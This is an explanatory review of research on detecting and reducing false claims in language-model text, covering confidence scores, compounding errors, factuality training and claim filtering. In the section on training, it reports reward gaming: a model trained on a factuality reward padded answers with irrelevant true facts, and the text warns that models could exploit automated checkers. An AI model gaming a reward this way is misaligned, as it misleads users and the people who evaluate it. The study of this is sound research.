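A model can be confidently wrong about a fact it gets right with a different prompt. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by whether the model can produce the right answer and by how certain it is of the wrong one.

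| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Resampling can expose the errors in the right-hand column but tends to miss those on the left.

The researchers had three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer every question six times. They counted a fact as known to a model if all six answers were right, and as unknown if none was. They classed about two-thirds of the answers to trivia questions as known, and about one-third of the answers in a harder set. For fewer than 6% of the questions, some but not all of the six answers were right.

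They then repeated the known questions with different introductions. Some asked for accuracy, some imitated a hesitant user, some resembled ordinary requests for help, and one described a weak student taking a hard test and contained deliberate typing errors. The models got 4% to 14% of the known questions wrong. Mistral 7B, for example, had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific when the prompt asked for factual, precise replies. The introductions may not be the only cause of these errors, because the new prompts also contained one solved example instead of three.

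Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors about known facts still counted as certain, depending on the model, questions and measure. The share was 15% to 31% for the three assistant models when certainty was measured by semantic entropy.

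Confident errors on questions a model can answer are striking but uncommon. Llama-3.1-8B could answer 66% of the trivia questions, but with realistic prompts it got about 5% of those wrong, or 3.4% of all the questions. If 9% to 43% of these errors were confident, the confident ones would affect 0.3% to 1.5% of all the questions. The model failed all six attempts on another 31%, so uninformed guesses may be the larger problem, though the study focuses on certainty misalignment.

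The distinction between known and unknown facts seems to reflect something inside the models. Simhi and colleagues used steering, which adds no new information, to shift the hidden states towards those typical of correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of errors about known trivia answers but only 5% to 7% of errors about unknown ones.

Confident errors were also more stable than other errors when the wording changed. With semantic entropy as the measure, two groups of realistic prompts shared 13% to 27% of their confident errors on the harder questions, compared with 4% to 10% for random selections of errors. Most confident errors still appeared with only one group of prompts, so varying the wording as well as the random draw might expose some of them. The experiment used answers of at most five tokens and prompts chosen to provoke mistakes, so its percentages don't apply to biographies.

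### Errors that build on earlier errors

In a long text, one false statement can become the premise for others. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied this in answers to questions on 401 topics. Claude labeled the claims using web search. In answers that mixed true and false claims, Qwen3-8B's next claim was false 50% of the time after a false claim and 29% of the time after a true one. For Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 80% and 74%. Neighboring claims often concern the same obscure subject, so some of this pattern would appear even if no error caused another.

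Errors also became more frequent towards the end of an answer. Chakrabarti estimates that Qwen3-32B's error rate rose from 11% at the start to about 28% at the end, while Qwen3-0.6B's rose from 63% to about 72%. The relative increase was far greater for the larger model, which is the basis for the study's title, but that model was still much more accurate at both points. The error rate rose by between 15 and 23 percentage points for every Qwen3 model from 1.7B upwards, with no steady trend by model size.

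Chakrabarti then compared the semantic entropy of the first false claim in an answer with that of the false claims following directly after it.

| Model | Entropy of first errors (nats) | Entropy of follow-on errors (nats) | Follow-on errors per first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 2.2 |

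Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for follow-on errors than for first errors, and the four models together made nearly four times as many follow-on errors as first errors. The smallest model made a large share of the follow-on errors, and the ratio of follow-on to first errors fell steadily as model size increased. All four models are far smaller than the leading models.

The comparison covers only false claims. To find errors, a score has to be worse for false claims than for true ones, and Chakrabarti doesn't report entropy for the true claims in the same answers. If the true claims had much lower entropy than the follow-on errors, semantic entropy could distinguish the two quite well.

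### Can a model's own probabilities reveal these errors?

Chakrabarti argues that the weakness is built into any score computed from the model alone. Suppose that a stronger model, called the oracle, reads the same text. For each possible next token x, the disagreement between the two is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x),

where p_M is the model's probability and p_O is the oracle's. Averaged over the tokens that the model might choose, the squared disagreement has two parts:

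average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ.

The average of δ equals the average surprisal of the model's choices under the oracle, minus the model's entropy. We can compute only the entropy without the oracle. Chakrabarti calls the variance of δ "risk", and we can't compute any part of it from the model alone.

In an invented example, the model gives "architect" a probability of 90% and "engineer" 10%, for an entropy of 0.33 nats. If the oracle gives the same probabilities, δ is 0 for both words. If the oracle reverses them, δ is 2.20 for "architect" and −2.20 for "engineer", so the square of the average δ is 3.09 and the variance is 1.74. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so any score based only on them is too.

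This proves that such a score can't always detect a disagreement, but it doesn't show how often the score will fail. The same algebra applies to first errors, where the model's entropy rose sharply at the same point as its disagreement with the oracle. A score can work well if the two usually rise together. In Chakrabarti's data, however, once the first false claim had begun, the rise in entropy halved within one token, while the rise in disagreement took three to five tokens to halve.

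The probability a model gives a claim also depends on the text before it. Once the model has written that someone is an architect, it is likely to mention an architecture firm next. A new biography, or a separate question about the person's career, starts without that premise. Comparing answers from several contexts can therefore reveal uncertainty that doesn't show in the probabilities at one point in the text.

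The semantic entropy test compared each claim with 25 independent, full answers to the same prompt. Each answer supported the claim, contradicted it or did not address it, and the score was the entropy of the 25 verdicts. The invented cases below illustrate a flaw in this rule.

| Claim | Supports / silent / contradicts | Entropy (nats) | Support count |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and in every answer | 25 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
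| False and in every answer | 25 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| False and disputed | 10 / 3 / 12 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| False and in only one answer | 1 / 24 / 0 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| False and contradicted by every answer | 0 / 0 / 25 | 0 | 0 |

The entropy is 0 whenever all the verdicts are the same, even if every answer contradicts the claim. It is also low when nearly every answer doesn't address the claim, as expected for an invented detail that depends on an earlier invention. Counting supporting answers would flag both cases. The only errors that both scores miss are those that appear in every answer.

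The low entropy of follow-on errors could therefore mean either that the other answers repeated the errors or that they didn't mention them. Chakrabarti doesn't report the verdicts separately. One answer that supports a claim and 24 that don't mention it give an entropy of 0.17. This matches the average for Qwen3-8B's follow-on errors, but many other mixtures would give the same average.

The study's appendix describes a second detector, the prompting method from SelfCheckGPT, which treats an answer that doesn't support a claim as evidence against it. This would have been a more direct test, but Chakrabarti gives no results for it and leaves a head-to-head comparison on follow-on errors to later work. Chakrabarti also didn't ask about the claims in a fresh context. The evidence shows a weakness in one way of scoring claims, but the broader conclusion that self-checks cannot detect follow-on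 errors remains untested.

The case for consulting a second model is stronger. In another experiment, Chakrabarti ran a larger model alongside each of six smaller ones. Where the two diverged sharply, the program adjusted the smaller model's probabilities to reduce the variance of δ without changing its average. The share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. These figures are an upper limit because they come from the best setting for each model, chosen after the results were in.

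A second model can also help detect errors after the text is finished. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues had a second model read each answer and trained another classifier on the second model's hidden states. Combining the two classifiers raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. This method needs truth labels for training, but the one in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) doesn't, because it computes entropy over answers pooled from several models. For many combinations of models, pooling worked substantially better than resampling one model. Neither method is likely to catch a misconception that all the models share.

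### Questioning the model about its claims

*IUQ* addresses this problem using only one model. It combines a support count with short questions that the model answers without seeing its earlier text, and it treats claims that follow doubtful ones as more doubtful.

For example, Llama 3.3 70B wrote a biography of Rory Byrne, a racing car designer, that described him as an Irish architect and invented a firm, a tower and two awards. All 11 claims were false. Three of the five full-length answers made Byrne an architect, so that claim had a support of 0.60. Six of the more specific inventions, including the firm and both awards, had a support of 0.20. Support was already low for most of the errors that followed from the false premise, but not for the premise itself.

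When asked separately for Byrne's profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. It then estimated how far each answer contradicted the text up to and including the claim. The claim's faithfulness is

F(c) = 1 − (average contradiction).

The estimates were 0.5, 1.0 and 1.0, which gives a faithfulness of 0.17 and marks the profession as doubtful. The first estimate seems too high, since "architect" agrees with the claim. The model judges its own answers here, so mistakes in its judgments affect the score.

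The doubt then carries over to later claims. For claim number i, it is

W(cᵢ) = Σⱼ (1 − F(cⱼ)) e^(−λ(i−j)),

where j runs from the first claim to claim i, and λ sets how quickly the influence of earlier claims fades. In the Byrne biography, the second claim has a faithfulness of 0.40 and so a doubt of 0.60 of its own. If the influence halves with each claim, it also inherits half of the first claim's 0.83, for a total of 1.02.

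Combining this doubt with the support count raised the AUROC on biographies for all six models tested, by up to 0.047 for Gemma 3. A version that added up all the earlier doubts without fading them averaged 0.812 across four models, slightly worse than the support count alone, so one bad claim evidently doesn't make every later claim equally suspect.

To test whether the gain comes from detecting errors that build on earlier ones, the researchers compared the short answers with the claims that came later in the text. This reversed version did worse than the original on all six models for biographies and on five of the six for LongFact. On biographies, though, it still beat the support count for every model and kept about two-fifths of the gain. Unlike the original, the reversed version also leaves out the claim itself, so some of the difference may come from checking each answer against its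 own claim, which has nothing to do with earlier errors. Comparing the answers with that claim alone would show whether it does.

A fresh question doesn't always remove a false premise, either. When asked separately which award Byrne had received, the model named an architecture medal all three times. The invented architecture prize in the biography therefore got a fairly high faithfulness of 0.72, and its low support was the only sign that it was false. If the model had named the same prize in every biography and short answer, the claim would have passed both checks.

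## What happens when the scores are used to train a model or edit its text?

Developers can use truthfulness scores to train a model to write fewer false claims, or to edit its answers. In tests on small models from 2023, training on confidence reduced errors in biographies, but the models also wrote fewer correct facts. Deleting low-confidence claims also removes true ones, which made up more than half of the deleted claims in one recent test.

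### From scores to preference pairs

Tian and colleagues turn scores into training data, without labeling texts by hand, by comparing several answers to the same prompt. They had Llama-1-7B write ten short biographies of each person at temperature 1. They scored each biography with either FActScore or the model's confidence and marked the higher-scoring text in each pair as preferred. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set gave 13,320 pairs, minus any ties. Six answers to each of 900 medical questions gave up to 13,500.

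A pair records which text scored higher but not by how much. Two texts that score 0.71 and 0.70 therefore count as much as two that score 0.95 and 0.40, although the first difference may be noise.

Supervised fine-tuning on all the sampled answers, good and bad, first teaches the model to write this kind of text. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. For a prompt x, a preferred text y₁ and a rejected text y₂, training minimizes

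L = −log σ(β [log (π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − log (π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x))]),

where π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the fine-tuned model it started from. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. At the start, both ratios are 1 and L is 0.69. With β at 0.1, making the preferred text ten times as likely and the rejected text a tenth as likely lowers L to 0.49.

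Only the training needs the scores. Afterwards, the model writes each answer once, without resampling or looking anything up.

### FActScore and confidence as training signals

Tian and colleagues published two sets of results. In the first version of their paper (2023), they tested the trained models on prompts about 59 people and 50 medical conditions. In the conference version (2024), they used 125 people and 100 conditions. The table shows Llama-2-7B's average number of correct and incorrect facts per answer.

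| Training | Biographies, 2023 | Biographies, 2024 | Medical, 2023 | Medical, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 13.5 / 6.5 | 11.8 / 6.8 | 10.7 / 6.2 |
| Pairs ranked by FActScore | 17.1 / 2.0 | 19.3 / 2.8 | 12.5 / 3.5 | 13.3 / 3.0 |
| Pairs ranked by largest-group share | 11.3 / 2.1 | 11.7 / 3.5 | 11.4 / 4.8 | 12.9 / 5.3 |
| Pairs ranked by expected confidence | – | 12.7 / 3.7 | – | 12.8 / 5.2 |

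In the 2023 biographies, confidence and FActScore each cut errors by about 60%, but only FActScore increased the number of correct facts. In the 2024 results, confidence did worse than FActScore. Training on the largest-group share cut errors in biographies by 46%, compared with 57% for FActScore. On medical answers, it cut them by only 15%, compared with 52%, although it added about two correct facts per answer.

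Tian and colleagues always sampled the confidence answers from Llama-1-7B, so only the experiments that trained Llama-1 used a model's own confidence. In most of these results, Llama-2 learned from the uncertainty of an older, weaker model. In the 2024 version, training Llama-1 raised the share of correct facts in its biographies from 70% to 82% with the largest-group share and to 81% with FActScore. But the model trained on confidence wrote 9.7 correct facts per biography, compared with 14.5 for the one trained on FActScore.

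The gains were much smaller for Llama-2-Chat, which, like most assistants, had already been trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences. Training on the largest-group share raised the accuracy of its biographies from 77.4% to 79.5%. The accuracy of its medical answers rose by less than a percentage point, and errors per answer rose from 6.7 to 7.2 as the answers got longer. Results on base models may therefore overstate how much this training would improve a finished assistant.

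The comparison also favors FActScore because it was used both to train a model and to measure success. A model might have learned to exploit the automated checker's mistakes. To test for this, Tian and colleagues paid people to check 25 texts from each of two versions of Llama-1, one with only supervised fine-tuning and the other trained on FActScore. These people found that accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical answers. Measured by FActScore, the gain was similar on biographies but larger on medical answers, from 53% to 81%.

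The human check didn't include any model trained on confidence. GPT-4 did count the errors in those models' texts, and across all the models its counts closely followed FActScore's. The confidence-trained models also couldn't have learned FActScore's quirks, since it wasn't used to rank their training pairs.

Training on confidence had one advantage over training on FActScore, which was more fluent text. GPT-4 compared 100 samples from each trained Llama model with samples from the fine-tuned model that the training started from. GPT-4 judged the trained model's text more fluent 75% of the time after training on the largest-group share, 80% after training on expected confidence, and 33% after training on FActScore.

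### Saying less, or saying safer things

A confidence score for a whole text is an average over its claims, so a model can raise it by leaving out the claims it is least sure of. If five claims score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.40, the average is 0.71. Without the last two, it is 0.88. Obvious or vague claims can also raise the average. For example, "Ma is a musician" is likely to score higher than a claim about a particular concert. A common misconception can score as high as a fact, so training on the scores might reinforce it.

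In the 2024 tests, training on the largest-group share reduced the number of facts per biography from 20.1 to 12.2 for Llama-1 and from 20.0 to 15.3 for Llama-2. After training on FActScore, the numbers were 18.3 and 22.1. Medical answers didn't shrink by more than 4% with either signal, so training on confidence doesn't always make a model say less.

The training did more than shorten the text, since Llama-1's biographies lost 63% of their incorrect facts but only 28% of their correct ones. Tian and colleagues did not measure whether the remaining facts were vaguer or better known. In at least one published sample, a biography of the filmmaker Greta Gerwig, the model trained on confidence still made specific false claims. It dated *Lady Bird* to 2012, five years too early, and said she played the title role in a film about Jackie Kennedy.

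Training on fixed pairs limits how far a model can exploit a score. If developers kept measuring how much the model agrees with itself throughout training, and used that as the score, the model could raise it by becoming more repetitive without becoming more accurate. Tian and colleagues avoided this risk by computing every score before training began.

The clearest evidence of gaming comes from a reference-based reward. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, scoring its answers as it produced them. When they asked the model who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, it said that he was an immigration attorney and that few details were available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well because nearly everything in it was true.

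Their final reward has three parts:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ B,

where T is the number of claims and F the number that web search results support. B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. The table shows what different combinations did, averaged over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

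| Parts of the reward | Supported claims, share | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

Rewarding accuracy, with or without a reward for detail, made the answers more accurate and detailed, but GPT-4o ranked them below the original model's. Chen and colleagues found that the model added general facts that had little to do with the question. A confidence score could have the same problem, since a model can be very confident about irrelevant facts, such as ones about immigration law.

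The accuracy reward didn't make answers shorter here, which may be partly due to the extra 1 in the denominator. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* points out that this term favors longer answers at the same accuracy. One correct claim earns 1/2, while 50 correct claims earn 50/51.

That October 2026 study also tried to reproduce five later training methods, including Chen and colleagues' but not Tian and colleagues'. It did not fully reproduce any of the published results. When the researchers trained the same Llama-3.1-8B model with each method, the gains over the untrained model were negligible. They ran only a tenth of the original training steps for Chen and colleagues' method, so its failure is weak evidence against the full version.

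One of the five methods, FAITH, uses a model's own uncertainty. It samples several answers to each training question and uses their consistency and semantic entropy to estimate what the model knows. Training with FAITH cut the average number of claims in the model's biographies from 27.6 to 0.6 and raised their accuracy from 35% to 37%, the highest of any method. But the researchers trace the short answers to other parts of the method. Its supervised stage uses one-word or very short answers as examples, and its reward accepts any fragment of the correct answer. The result therefore doesn't show that training on uncertainty makes models say less, though it does show that accuracy can be misleading without a count of claims.

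### Training accuracy and confidence separately

*Think Through Uncertainty* uses confidence to select what goes into an answer. Its method, CURE, trains a model to list the atomic claims it might include and attach a probability to each, such as 0.3 for a date it can't confirm. LoVeC trained similar ratings for whole sentences.

CURE's training labels come from outside the model. VeriScore checks the claims against search results, and a larger Llama model then rewrites the confidence values to match the verdicts. It assigns values above 0.8 to supported claims, about 0.5 to inconclusive ones and close to 0 to unsupported ones. CURE therefore needs a reference throughout training, but not when it answers a question.

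After some initial training on format and relevance, the method uses DPO to improve the confidence values. Both texts in a preference pair make the same claims and differ only in the confidence and the reasoning about it, so the model can't satisfy the preference by writing about something easier.

A final stage of reinforcement learning improves the claims themselves. Apart from penalties for breaking the format or straying from the question, the reward for a list of claims is

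R = Σₖ (zₖ − 0.6),

where zₖ is 1 if claim k is supported and 0 if it is not. A supported claim adds 0.4 and an unsupported one subtracts 0.6, so a claim is worth making only if it has more than a 60% chance of being supported. Unlike an average, this sum gives the model a reason to include every claim above that level. If the penalty were 1 instead of 0.6, a true claim would earn nothing and silence would be the safest choice. The researchers did find that a penalty of 1 made the model too cautious.

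The final stage leaves the tokens that express confidence out of the update. When the researchers instead trained accuracy and calibration together, about 95% of the stated confidences rose above 0.9. As the model's claims became more accurate, high confidence was justified more often, but the model also expressed it about false claims.

CURE training raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's claims that were supported from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. This comparison isn't exact, because the checker graded CURE's own list of claims but had to extract the original model's claims from its text. The AUROC of CURE's confidence values was 0.669 on LongFact, compared with 0.591 for the original model's token probabilities, but on biographies it was slightly lower, at 0.676 compared with 0.691. Even with outside labels, the training made the model much more accurate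 without making its confidence especially good at separating true claims from false ones.

### Deleting doubtful claims

One can also remove doubtful claims from a model's answer without changing the model. Jiang and colleagues proposed uncertainty-aware decoding, in which a program scores the claims in an answer, drops those that score below a cut-off and has a language model rewrite the rest as connected text. This takes one more generation than scoring the claims alone.

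Bouchard and colleagues tested how accuracy changed as they dropped more claims. When they removed the half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims about people with the lowest confidence scores, the share of correct claims rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. Support counts and graph measures gave the largest gains. Question resampling helped less, in line with its lower AUROC.

The filter also removes many true claims. In the same figures, 72 of every 100 claims are true. The filter keeps 50 claims, about 45 of them true, so it removes about 23 of the 28 false claims and about 27 of the 72 true ones. True details that the model rarely mentions are especially likely to be removed. The trade-off gets worse as models improve, because a smaller share of the removed claims is false.

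The errors that remain after filtering are also harder to notice. About one in ten of the remaining claims is false, and when the filter uses a support count, these are the errors the model tends to repeat. Bouchard and colleagues warn that the edited text looks more confident than the original and may encourage too much trust, because the reader can't see which claims the filter removed or why. Their software therefore also reports the original answer, each claim's score and whether the filter kept the claim. For an editor, marking doubtful claims in the original text may be more useful than deleting them.

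### Making doubtful claims vaguer

A model unsure of someone's exact birth date may still be sure of the year. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) proposes selective abstraction, which replaces a doubtful claim with a less specific one.

The model first splits its answer into atomic claims and states its confidence in each. For every claim with confidence below a cut-off, it writes increasingly vague versions and rates its confidence in those too. The program keeps the most specific version above the cut-off, or deletes the claim if no version qualifies. The model then combines the remaining claims into a new text.

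To measure what this preserves, Goren and colleagues estimate how far a claim narrows down the possibilities. If E is the set of all entities of a given type and E_c the set that fits claim c, then

information(c) = 1 − log |E_c| / log |E|.

They count the entities in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The table shows the formula applied to a claim about Alan Turing, using invented confidence values.

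| Version of the claim | Confidence | People who fit | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing was born in London | 0.70 | 20,313 | 0.39 |
| Turing was born in England | 0.95 | 135,340 | 0.28 |
| No claim | – | 12,352,844 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.85, the program would choose "England" and keep about 70% of the information, whereas deletion would keep none. But this measure counts a false birthplace as much as an equally precise true one, so some of the information "lost" through editing may be misinformation.

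Goren and colleagues compared making claims vaguer with deleting them, using five models, including GPT-5.2, on biographies and LongFact questions. For each method, they plotted the share of incorrect claims against the share of information retained at different cut-offs. A smaller area under this curve means fewer errors for the same amount of information. Making claims vaguer gave a smaller area than deleting them for every model. On average, the area was 21% smaller for biographies and 13% smaller for LongFact. For GPT-5.2's biographies, it was 36% smaller.

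Making claims vaguer seems to matter more than producing a step-by-step series of versions. The full method reduced the area by only 7% to 8% on average compared with simply asking the model to revise each doubtful claim. Another alternative, which sampled five answers and merged what they had in common, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher on biographies and 26 points higher on LongFact at the same level of information.

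Selective abstraction works only if the model is uncertain about its false claims, because it leaves confident errors unchanged. In the researchers' tests, the model's stated confidence worked better than token probabilities or P(True). Selective abstraction also can't correct a claim with no truth in it. If someone never won an award, replacing the name of an invented prize with "an award" leaves the claim false.

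### Choosing a cut-off with a guarantee

Removing claims that score below 0.85 doesn't guarantee that 85% of the rest are true, since most claim scores are poorly calibrated. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting error limits, chooses the cut-off by testing it on labeled examples. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applied it to text from language models.

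Suppose an editor wants at least 80% of edited answers to contain no false claims. The editor collects nine typical answers, checks every claim against a source and notes the highest score that any false claim received in each answer. An answer with no false claims gets 0. In order, the nine results might be

0, 0, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.62, 0.71, 0.90.

For n answers and a permitted failure rate α, the cut-off is the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth value is 0.71. When the model writes a new answer, the program deletes every claim that scores 0.71 or lower.

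If the new answer comes from the same source as the nine others, its highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to hold any of the ten places when ranked with theirs. So it has at least an eight-in-ten chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the filter removes it and every other false claim in the answer.

This argument works for any score, but with a poor score the filter must delete more text to meet the guarantee. Consistent errors can give false claims the maximum score. If more than 20% of answers contain such a claim, the cut-off will tend towards that maximum and the filter will meet the guarantee by deleting everything.

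Requiring a long answer to contain no false claims is a strict standard. If an answer has 25 claims that are each 98% likely to be true, and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 60%. Goren and colleagues instead choose a cut-off for selective abstraction that limits the overall share of incorrect claims. They ran 500 trials on each set of questions, using 30% of the prompts for calibration. The average error rate stayed close to the target, with some variation between trials.

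Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge two limits to the guarantee. It holds only on average over prompts and possible calibration sets, so accuracy may differ between subjects or users. It can also fail if the new prompts differ from the calibration prompts. For example, a cut-off chosen on biographies of famous people may not give the guaranteed accuracy on biographies of obscure people.

Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, found that the first limit matters in practice. Standard methods worked well across a whole set of biographies, but their guarantees failed within some subgroups, defined by attributes such as whether the subject was a man or a woman. In an invented example, 98% of answers about one group are free of errors but only 58% of answers about another are. If the first group makes up 80% of the total, the overall rate is 90%,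 which hides the second group's much lower rate. Methods that take the subgroups into account gave better results within them while preserving the overall guarantee. However, these methods need to know which group each text belongs to, and small groups provide few labeled examples.

All these methods depend on labeled claims, so they still need the reference that a reference-free score was meant to avoid. The editing method needs it only once for each kind of prompt, which may be practical. But if the checker accepts false claims during calibration, the method guarantees only that the text agrees with the checker, not that it is true.

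Deleting claims can also leave the rest of a text without support, for instance when a filter removes one step of an argument but keeps the conclusion. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore looks for claims that are true and coherent together. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) builds the confidence requirement into the sampling of answers instead of filtering them afterwards. At the same accuracy target, its answers were more useful than filtered ones, especially when their claims depended strongly on one another. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) uses imprecise language instead of deleting claims, and also trains a model to adjust how specific its claims are. It tests the approach on short factual questions, where a vaguer answer doesn't have to fit with the rest of a long text.
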